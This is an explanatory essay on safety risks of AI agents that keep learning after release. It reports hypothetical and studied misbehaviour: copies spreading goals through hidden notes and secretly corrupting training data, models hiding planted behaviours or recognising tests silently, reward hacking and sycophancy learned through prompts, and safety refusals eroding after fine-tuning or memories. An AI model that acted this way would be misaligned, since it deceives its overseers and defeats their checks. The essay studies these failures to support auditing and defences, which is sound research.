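Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) that copies could pass on goals as well as methods. Suppose one copy, in an unusual situation, comes to want influence over what happens after its task ends. It then has a reason to make later copies want the same thing, and a shared memory gives it a way to do so. A copy that only wants to finish its current task has no such reason. Goals that involve lasting influence could therefore become common even if they start very rare, and Mallen thinks many of them would be dangerous.

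In Mallen's example, an AI dislikes something about how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does nothing lasting about this, but occasionally it leaves later copies a note that people cannot read. Over many sessions, the concern could become strong enough for copies to secretly corrupt the next model's training data.

Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, expect more opportunities for what one agent learns to spread to others. They think agents that learn on the job will share memory banks or even weight updates, because communicating only through the context is inefficient. An early case of this sharing is when several Claude Code agents read the same instruction file while working on one task. The paper also describes how problems could build on each other. An agent might pick up a bad habit from its work, turn it into a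 general goal by reflecting on it, and then pass that goal on.

How easily a model could send a message to later versions depends on the type of weight update. Mallen notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback gives a model no intended way to do this, because people decide what to reward. With Cursor's kind of training, a model would have to behave strategically during training to send a message, perhaps in coordination with other copies. Training on the text of agents' past work would let it do so more directly.

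There is still little evidence for the spread of goals. In 2025, Mallen called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) argues that spread during use, for instance through shared code, is the most plausible way for current AIs to become consistently hostile to their developers' aims. It still considers this quite unlikely, because current AIs are not reliable or stealthy enough, or good enough at long-term planning. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* reports early results in which leading models sometimes continued harmful actions that were already under way. If this is common, one misaligned model could lead others to continue harmful actions they would not have started.

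A commenter on Mallen's post doubts that text memories would spread a desire for power, because the model's weights stay the same and keep pulling its behavior back toward its trained character. Memories that bring quick success would also spread faster than ones that serve a distant goal. The commenter expects copies to spread faults already seen in training, such as careless work and cheating on tests. The DeepMind experiment fits this prediction, because the agents shared a trick that raised their scores and showed no sign of trying to spread a goal.

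A reply in the same discussion argues that an agent in use has more reason than one in training to care about what later copies will want, because those copies will take over its work. In training, the work usually disappears when the task ends. The commenter accepts that long-term thinking is more natural in use, but still thinks harmful goals are unlikely to spread as long as memories are text.

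People can read text and look for signs that a goal is spreading, but an agent can also copy text far more easily than weights. If everything an agent has learned is in files, it could send those files elsewhere and start new agents from them without stealing the model. Subramani and colleagues, who generally favor text memory, accept that it is more dangerous in this respect, but they worry more about shared memories that people cannot read.

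Developers can limit the spread of goals by giving groups of copies separate memories, clearing those memories periodically, or running some copies without any. Mallen also suggests having a copy without the shared memories check the work of the others, though it may lack the background to recognize a harmful action. For weight updates, Subramani and colleagues suggest a little extra training in the intended character before each release. Separate memories also slow the spread of useful lessons. They might have slowed the spread of the grading trick in the DeepMind experiment, but the agents also passed it on in direct messages.

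## Can people see what an agent has learned?

People can read anything an agent keeps as text. To find the false lesson about the payment test, a developer could open the release skill file, search all the agent's notes for "payment test", and compare this week's files with last month's to see which line changed. If the lesson is in an adapter, the developer can only look at millions of numbers, none of which represents the lesson on its own.

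Text also lets people check that something is absent. A developer who reads all the release instructions and finds nothing about skipping tests knows that the lesson isn't there. Nobody can read weights this way. The developer can ask the model whether the payment test is optional, but a correct answer doesn't show that the lesson is absent, since a model can give the corrected fact and still act on the old one. Even training meant to remove knowledge may leave it in place. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge about computer security and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

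The same difference applies to automatic filters. Subramani and colleagues point out in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* that a filter on a text memory can check what the agent kept from a session, while a filter on training data can check only what the model was trained on, and models sometimes generalize from their training unexpectedly. An attacker could also feed an agent harmful examples one at a time, which would make them harder to detect than a complete set.

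### What does a readable note leave out?

How much people can see of what an agent has learned depends on how its memory system stores and retrieves memories, whether people can detach those memories from the model, and how the model uses them.

| Property | Files that the agent opens | Notes that software finds by meaning | Adapter or changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Text | Text, with lists of numbers for the search | Numbers only |
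| Retrieval | The log shows which files the agent opened | The log can show which notes the search returned, but not in plain terms why | No separate step, because the weights take part in every output |
| Detaching | People can delete a line or a file | People can delete a note and its search entry | People can detach a whole adapter, but need an earlier version to undo other changes |
| Use | Visible if the model mentions the note in its reasoning | Visible if the model mentions the note in its reasoning | Usually not visible |

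Text has a clear advantage in storage and detaching, but a smaller one in retrieval and use, because someone who reads the store can see which notes were available to the agent but not which ones it used. A log of retrieved notes provides much of this missing information.

Even if a note reached the context, the agent may have ignored it, or followed a habit from its weights that happened to agree with it. A developer can check whether the note affects the agent's behavior by repeating the task several times with and without it. If the agent skips the payment test in nine of ten runs with the note and in one of ten without it, the note has an effect. But this takes many runs, and someone first has to suspect the note.

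Reading the model's written reasoning takes less work, but the reasoning may never mention the note. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, describe three further limits. Written reasoning is less likely to reveal a choice the model makes in an instant. It also covers only the tasks the model has met so far, so the model can still behave unexpectedly in a rare situation. A developer who finds a bad strategy in the reasoning has no direct way to edit it out.

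Newer models may make this worse. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that needs fewer written steps can presumably also act on a note without mentioning it.

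A model may also respond to a text in a way that a person reading it doesn't expect. Biddulph and Carroll had a model delete the parts of an instruction text that described how to cheat a scoring program. In a few cases, the remaining wording still led the agent to cheat, though less often than before.

There may also be too much text for people to read. One user's history can reach a million tokens, and a company may run thousands of agents. Comparing versions lets people read only the changes, but there are many of these when an agent rewrites its lessons after every task. Developers can have another model read the notes, but then they depend on what that model flags. If nobody reads the store, people get little warning of problems, although they can still search it after something has gone wrong.

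### What traces does training leave in a model?

Developers who keep the old version of a model can compare it with the new one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes inside its layers as it processes each token. They ran both versions on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the training. For each of the first five token positions j, they took the activations h from the middle layer and computed:

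δⱼ = average over all texts of (h from the new model − h from the old model)

The researchers had a model translate δ into the words it most resembled, which included "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes. They also added a multiple of δ to the new model's activations while it answered unrelated questions, which exaggerated the effects of the training. Training on lists of numbers had given one model a preference for cats. When the researchers amplified this change and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the joke included a "cozy cat coffee".

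GPT-5 then tried to work out from these activation results what each of 33 models, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, had learned. It could also send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the general aim of the training for 91 percent of the models. For 30 percent, its description was detailed enough to score at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Without the activation results, but with 50 prompts, it identified the general aim for 39 percent and reached that level of detail for 1 percent.

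The method is therefore much better at identifying the subject of the training than what the agent learned about it. If an update to the coding agent produced the words "payment" and "test", a developer would know the update's subject, but not whether the agent had learned to run the test or to skip it.

The traces also depend on narrow training. Minder and colleagues think they arise because all the training examples share a subject, so the model learns to expect that subject everywhere. Adding one part unrelated text to ten parts training text weakened the traces considerably. With equal parts, GPT-5's average score no longer rose above 2. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

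An agent's experience usually mixes different kinds of work. A month on the online shop covers databases, summaries, builds and releases, so training on all of it may leave weaker traces than those found in the test models. Replay, the common remedy for forgetting, also adds unrelated text to the training, which might make an update harder to interpret.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got better results on mixed training by comparing the models' outputs. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. For each token v after a text x, their method computes:

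Δᵛ(x) = new model's score for v − old model's score for v

The software does this at many positions in ordinary texts, records the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and lists the tokens it recorded most often. A model trained on cake baking may raise the score of "cake" even in a text about something else. The comparison detects this rise even when it is too small for the model ever to write the word there. The method needs only the scores, so an auditor can use it without access to the model's internal activity.

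Kocher and colleagues found more relevant words than the activation method did at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text as training text. On models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to more than a third of the biases. The software can also group words whose scores rise together. For a model trained on both cake baking and comments in computer code, it produced one group about baking and another about code. A third group was almost entirely words in capital letters, which reflected the headings in the training documents rather than anything the documents taught.

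Shone and Dunlap compare individual neurons, the small computing units in a model's feed-forward layers, before and after fine-tuning. The comparison also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. All three methods need a copy of the model from before training, which gives developers another reason to keep old versions.

### Turning internal activity into sentences

A list of words reveals little about what a model does with a subject. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a system trained to describe activations in full sentences. It starts with two copies of the model under study. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations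 are close to the originals, so the description has to contain much of the same information.

This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, or even understandable. In tests on three Claude models, however, the descriptions became more informative as training continued. For example, they mentioned a user's occupation when the conversation implied it.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model recognized that it was being tested but did not mention it, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, automated auditors investigated a model that researchers had deliberately given bad behavior. Auditors with the descriptions did better than those without them, and some succeeded without seeing the model's training data.

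Each description covers the model's activity on one input, not everything its weights contain. A lesson about the payment test might appear only when the auditor gives the model a text about releases. Someone reading a skill file doesn't have to guess which input will reveal the lesson.

### How often do auditors find a planted trait?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different tools help an auditor. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favoring a country. The versions covered every combination of the 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to admit them.

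The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one additional tool, and at the end it made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess matched the planted behavior. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model and tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
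| Many answers whose opening words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second model wrote many different prompts. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

Results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. If the model had learned it from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of audits. If it had learned from example conversations, the gains were modest and largely disappeared after the stronger secrecy training. After the weaker secrecy training, tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models trained on documents, but left it at about 34 percent for models trained on conversations.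 An agent that trains on its own trajectories also learns from examples of behavior, so it is probably closer to the models trained on conversations, which were harder to audit.

In another respect, the test was harder than ordinary oversight, because the models had been trained to hide their behavior. Before that training, they often admitted the behavior when asked. An agent that has picked up a bad habit by accident hasn't been trained to hide it, so asking it directly is a sensible first step.

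Useful evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes underused a tool, could not separate relevant results from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. A stronger auditor might make fewer of these mistakes.

The auditor knew that each model had a planted behavior. A developer checking a real update doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to decide how much a clean result means. Let p be the probability of a hidden behavior before the audit and s the share of such behaviors that the audit finds. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that a behavior is present after a clean result is:

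p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If p is 50 percent and s is 58 percent, a clean audit lowers the probability only to about 30 percent. With ordinary chat alone, the probability would still be about 39 percent.

Kocher and colleagues describe earlier contests that also show how difficult this is. In one, teams searched for 52 planted biases, and some failed after tens of hours of work. In another, auditors had to work out which of five models deliberately did badly on certain tests. Two of the five did, and the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly.

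In a December 2026 statement, Lindsey was cautious about relying on these tools. Anthropic's team is making progress in translating internal activity into text, and the company already bases some of its monitoring of deployed models on such methods, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team has also shifted from trying to explain a model's mechanisms completely to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. People would need a complete explanation to confirm that a belief is absent from a model's weights, and neither team now makes such an explanation its main goal.

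### Can an agent learn by rewriting its prompt?

Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by having the agent learn in readable form from the start. Biddulph and Carroll do this with prompt optimization. A model attempts a set of tasks and a program scores the results. A second model then reads the attempts and their scores and writes better instructions for the first. The process repeats without changing the weights, so anything the agent learns has to be in the instructions.

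Biddulph and Carroll used a program called GEPA. The paper that introduced it, *GEPA*, argues, as Letta does, that words can teach a model more than single scores. It also says the method can outperform reinforcement learning. But in two of Biddulph and Carroll's three test environments, no prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning did.

Each environment had a deliberate flaw that rewarded bad behavior:

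- Multiple-choice questions, half of which included a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The model earned points for following the hint.
- Conversations with users who held mistaken or doubtful ideas. The model earned points for agreeing with users who had trusted its advice in the past, but not with skeptical ones.
- Word chains that the model had to build and then criticize. Pointing out its own mistakes could lower its score.

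Most of the prompts that led to frequent cheating described the cheating openly. Models that learned to cheat just as often through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. The comparison somewhat favors prompts, because the researchers chose tasks on which a model can cheat without reasoning about it first.

One prompt for the second environment instructed the model to look through its memories of the user. The model should confirm the user's suspicions if the user usually acted on advice without checking it, and call them a delusion if the user consulted doctors or lawyers. A developer could find this rule by reading one page, but if the model had learned it through training, the rule would be stored only in the weights.

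Developers can then delete the bad rule and keep the useful ones. Doing so generally reduced cheating and improved performance on the real task. Once people have checked the cleaned prompt, developers could also use self-distillation to train it into the weights. They would still have to test whether the trained model had learned anything that wasn't in the prompt.

Prompts do not reveal habits that a model already has. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out the criticism even before any optimization, so the new prompts did not need to mention this trick. Likewise, an agent's notes record what it has learned since its original training, not what it would do anyway. A single prompt may also be too short to hold everything an agent learns over months of varied work.

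Prompt optimization can also help people understand a change that training has already made. Biddulph and Carroll trained a model with reinforcement learning and gave examples of its work to the prompt optimizer GEPA, which then found better prompts, even when the examples omitted the trained model's reasoning. A prompt that makes the original model behave like the trained one describes, in readable form, at least part of what the training taught. A commenter on their work suggests using activation tools to examine any remaining difference between the two models.

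## Do safety tests still hold after an agent has learned?

Before a company releases a model, testers check whether it refuses harmful requests and whether it has dangerous abilities. They test one fixed version and assume that users will get the same one. This assumption is false for an agent that learns from its work. The online shop's coding agent might pass every test in January, then learn from six months of releases, bug reports and complaints. By July, the January results may no longer describe how it behaves.

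### How a test result goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change as people use it, and three ways its safety test results could become outdated without an attacker. It could get better at breaking into computers because security researchers discuss weaknesses with it for good reasons. It could refuse less often because users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose. It could also learn to recognize the style of a test and behave more carefully during tests than in ordinary use. Constant testing may not solve the problem, since a model that learns from every conversation also learns from the tests.

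The essay limits this argument to weights, because someone can simply delete a harmful document from a store. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) also includes the context and external stores, treating the conversation, stored notes and weights together as the system's state. A test measures behavior in one state, and a new note changes that state just as a weight update does.

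The two positions are compatible. A bad note may be easier to remove, but someone first has to notice that the agent has become less safe, and tests of the agent without its notes can't show that.

### What harmless training does to refusals

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, then sent them harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of these requests that got an unsafe answer. Two of the versions had extra training in refusing, with about 10,000 examples, before this fine-tuning.

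| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights trained | 100 examples, adapter | 5,000 examples, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, extra refusal training | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, extra refusal training | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

Adapters gave good protection at first, but less as the training data grew. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found that training an adapter on school mathematics problems made two models substantially less safe. An agent could reach 5,000 examples quickly. Fang and colleagues, for example, trained their adapters on about 1,800 practice answers after every session. However, they used self-distillation, which may affect refusals differently.

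Tests of ability could miss this damage. After adapter training on 5,000 examples, Llama's rate of unsafe answers rose from 6.2 to 44.8 percent, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 3.3 points. Training all the weights on 100 examples lowered the MMLU score by 13.6 points, which suggests that those settings were harsh. Gentler settings preserved other abilities in Joshi and colleagues' experiments and might preserve refusals too.

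Some earlier research attributed unsafe answers to a few unusual training examples whose effect on the weights conflicts with safety training. Guo and colleagues therefore used two methods to pick the 100 examples that conflicted least. After training on these, Llama still gave unsafe answers to between 53 and 71 percent of the harmful requests, so removing the most conflicting examples isn't enough.

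The models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers copied the final layer's activity at the start of the answer from the safe version of Llama into the damaged version. This restored 97 percent of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. Forcing the answer to begin with an apology also lowered the rate of unsafe answers, from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the version with extra refusal training. The harmless training seems to have disrupted the last step, in which the model turns its recognition of harm into a refusal.

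Repairing the refusals took few examples for the same reason. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000 harmless ones. But a developer will add those examples only after finding that refusals have weakened, which requires testing refusals after each update.

### When a bad habit spreads to other behavior

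Training a model on one narrow fault can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. After the same kind of training, GPT-4.1 gave such answers about half the time and weaker models almost never did, so tests on small models may understate the risk.

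The effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. Models trained on secure code did not show it, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class.

If the coding agent trains on releases in which it quietly skipped a required payment test, it may also learn to misbehave in other ways. Betley and colleagues cite a study that found broad misbehavior after training on examples of reward hacking. However, most research on this effect has used artificial data in which every example is bad. An agent's real records mix good work with bad, which would probably weaken the effect.

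Screening the records may not catch every problem. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-4.1 trained on flawed code wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. An agent that trains on records written by a faulty copy of itself might therefore pick up a trait that no reader could find in the text.

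### Memories of harmless tasks

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay the same. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents collect text memories from harmless tasks on websites and in simulated homes. The agents retrieved three memories at each step of later work. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks.

To check whether the longer context was the cause, the researchers also replaced the memories with general instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks on which each agent behaved unsafely.

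| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

On household tasks, memories raised the rate for these five models by 2.6 to 8.9 points. Context length explains little of the increase. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behavior and found that most of the memories responsible described how to carry out a task. These memories made the agent more inclined to act and included no reason to stop. Retrieving more memories at a time made behavior worse.

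Some agents had become more able to complete a harmful task rather than more willing. In 18 to 39 percent of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory mainly helped the agent produce output in the right format, which it had failed to do before. Adding memories of refusals made agents safer but also made them refuse some harmless tasks.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found a larger drop in refusals by a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds repairing software and summarized the strategies it had used. With these summaries in its context, it refused 54.4 percent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 percent. Telling it to treat memories as references and make its own decision raised refusals only to 66.9 percent.

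### Do weights and text fail in different ways?

Shao and colleagues also studied models trained on self-generated tasks. The models' safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. By contrast, a simulated customer-service agent with text memory behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then suddenly became unsafe by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. Regular tests could catch a gradual decline early, but an agent can change suddenly between two tests. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and tasks were different and the sudden change comes from one simulated service.

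Repairing weights was also harder here than in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to only 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

*Membrane* (2026) compares the two places more directly. It studies guards, which are models that screen requests for attacks, and uses the same past interactions either to fill a guard's text memory or to fine-tune a guard. After fine-tuning, the guard LlamaGuard-3 let almost no attacks through, but it wrongly blocked 14.4 percent of harmless requests, about three times as many as the memory-based guard. According to the paper, this is because a new memory affects only the requests that retrieve it, while training changes how the guard classifies every request. The result does not settle which place is safer, because the memory-based guard used a different model and the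 ranking of the two approaches changed with the test conditions.

The advantage of text also depends on retrieving memories selectively. Zhao and colleagues' agents retrieved memories at every step, so harmless notes could influence dangerous tasks too. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which tests its authors' own memory system, argues for keeping weights fixed partly because every weight update requires a new round of safety tests. The results from Zhao and Shao suggest that developers who store experience as text also need to keep testing.

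### Bounded updates and revised goals

In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues distinguish bounded from unbounded updates. Bounded updates can move an agent only a limited distance from the tested version, while unbounded updates allow small changes to add up until people can learn little about the agent from the old test results. They consider unbounded updates especially risky when people can't read them, as is usually the case with updates to weights.

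One concern is that an agent may revise its goals and keep the revision. Suppose a coding agent is told to release quickly and to protect customers' data. When the two conflict, the agent reasons that speed matters more if only a few customers are affected. If it saves that conclusion, it can apply it to the next conflict and later turn it into a broader principle.

An agent could also reconsider its goals when people's wishes are unclear, or when it changes its understanding of something its values depend on, such as consciousness. Developers may even ask for such reflection. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its values and find that it endorses them. Reflection could improve an agent's values, as moral reasoning has led people to extend their concern to animals, but it could also justify terrible acts by taking a simple principle to an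 extreme.

No experiment in the essay shows an agent revising its goals in this way, and according to the essay, several other researchers disagree with its authors about what would trigger such a revision. If an agent did revise its goals, a monitor could find the new principle more easily in a text file than in weights.

Testers would struggle to reproduce these conditions before release. They could write a large artificial memory, but it would be hard to imitate months of experience in which each event led to the next. Subramani and colleagues think AI companies may therefore keep agents with unbounded updates mostly inside the company and release fixed snapshots after testing them. Testers could then re-examine a snapshot, but people inside the company would still be working with an agent that keeps changing.

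### Fixed agents can also become unsafe

Keeping an agent unchanged has risks too. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that a fixed agent gets worse as the world around it changes. Prices, equipment and laws change, and an agent's own actions can change how people behave. A coding agent with fixed knowledge might keep recommending a library after someone has discovered a serious security flaw in it. They conclude that fixed systems either become unsafe or need people to step in and retrain them, which carries its own risks.

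The main examples offered for learning after release are about performance. Cursor's code-completion system, which learns from live use, made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 percent more often. Lyft used continual learning to match drivers with passengers and earned more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. These results show that learning in use can be worthwhile, but they don't show that it preserves refusals or other safe behavior. The argument also applies only to systems that receive reliable feedback after release, and users' ratings of an agent are often unreliable.

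When people retrain an agent, they have a natural point at which to test it, an advantage that is played down in the argument. An agent with fixed weights can also read about the flawed library in an external store. The case for continued learning is therefore stronger than the case for continual changes to weights. Behdin and colleagues do recommend precautions, including monitoring safety during use and keeping an earlier policy ready in case the learning one behaves unexpectedly. Lyft alternated between its old and new systems in live use to measure the difference.

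### Testing how an agent changes

Pacchiardi and colleagues would ideally test a system after every change, but this isn't practical when thousands of copies learn separately from different users. They propose testing how the agent changes as it learns instead. Before release, many copies of the agent would go through long series of sessions with simulated users, some ordinary and some hostile. At regular intervals, the testers would pause the learning and measure each copy's abilities and behavior. They would then train a monitor on these histories to predict how a deployed agent's abilities and behavior will change.

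The proposal faces two obstacles. Tiny differences in experience may grow until two nearly identical agents behave very differently, as small disturbances do in the weather. An agent may also have several stable patterns of behavior, and the simulated sessions may never lead it into the bad one. No number of good histories can rule out either problem, although a single example is enough to prove that one exists. The proposal has not yet been tested as a whole. The recommended next steps are to try it on current agents and to build new ones whose learning stops or rolls back when the monitor can no longer predict it.

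### Gates that accept nothing

A simpler safeguard is a gate like ENGRAM's, which accepts only updates that pass a test. In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) point out that a gate can look perfectly safe because it rejects every update.

Their gates run the old and new versions on matched tests and accept an update only if the new task has improved and no earlier skill has fallen by more than a margin ε. One common statistical rule allows for the largest possible differences between results. For m comparisons and an allowed error probability α, it needs at least this many pairs of tests per comparison:

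n ≥ 2 × log(2m/α) / ε²

In Ma and Wu's example, there are three comparisons, the margin is 5 percentage points and α is about 0.03. The rule needs 4,229 pairs per comparison, or 25,374 test runs in all, even if the two versions get the same result every time. A different rule counts how often the results actually differ. If they never do, it needs only:

n ≥ log β / log(1 − ε)

Here β is the error probability allowed for each statistical bound, about 0.0025, and the answer is 117 pairs.

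Ma and Wu compared the rules in a simple simulation in which an agent learned to push ten kinds of object, with up to 2,000 test runs per update.

| Method | Updates accepted | Final success rate | Loss of earlier skills, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0% | 31.4% | 0 |
| Gate with the first rule | 0% | 31.4% | 0 |
| Gate with the second rule | 37.1% | 59.6% | 0 |
| No gate, plain fine-tuning | 100% | 28.1% | 79.9 |
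| No gate, training with replay | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The first gate adopted no harmful updates, but its agent learned nothing, and a report that listed only harmful updates would miss that failure. Ma and Wu therefore want developers to also report missed opportunities, which are rounds where a good update was available but the agent didn't adopt one. Even with the better gate, the agent missed 60.4 percent of them. Replay worked best without any gate, so the simulation doesn't show that gates are always worth using. The simulation is also far simpler than a language agent's work, and it measured skills rather than refusals.

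Safety tests may need many more runs, because serious failures should be rare and even a small increase matters. Under the second formula, ruling out an increase of 0.1 percentage points would take about 6,000 pairs per comparison, even if the two versions never differed.

### Learning without changing the released file

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, limit the updates themselves. Developers often make a model smaller by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels, which a computer can store in four bits. Every number within a certain interval rounds to the same level. In-Cell Learning trains each weight only inside its interval:

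new weight = released weight + M × tanh(s × u)

Here u is the change that an adapter proposes, s is a scaling factor and M is the largest change that stays safely inside the interval. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, training can't push the weight past its limit. Rounding the updated weights gives back the released file, and subtracting the update restores the original model. Liu and colleagues confirmed this for about 24 billion weights in their largest model. On released Qwen3 and Gemma models, the method stored 83 to 99 percent of a collection of real facts.

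Users run the updated model, however, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the original tests apply to it. Small weight changes can still have large effects. In one experiment, after an update's training had gone badly wrong, the researchers moved every weight back inside its interval. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still about 2.1 million, compared with below 30 for a working model. In another, learning six tasks in sequence lowered the score on a test of common sense by 13.7 points.

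The intervals also fill up. To make more room, developers have to round the updated weights again, which creates a new release that needs its own tests. The method's main safety benefit is therefore that developers can restore the tested version exactly. A detachable adapter also allows this, but keeping the changes inside the intervals reduced forgetting as well, in all 16 runs that trained normally and allowed a comparison.

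### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Oxford essay argues that current rules, including the European Union's AI Act, assume a clear line between developing a system and using it. The Act does address some systems that keep learning. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must assess whether the system meets the legal requirements before selling it and again after a substantial modification. Under Article 43, a change from continued learning does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15 requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it later learns from.

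An online shop's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk. The Act's separate code of practice for general-purpose models calls for monitoring after release, as Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) note in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*.

Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until 2028, so providers need to check which dates are now in force. The exception for planned changes relies on providers to foresee what their systems will learn, which Pacchiardi and colleagues warn may sometimes be impossible.
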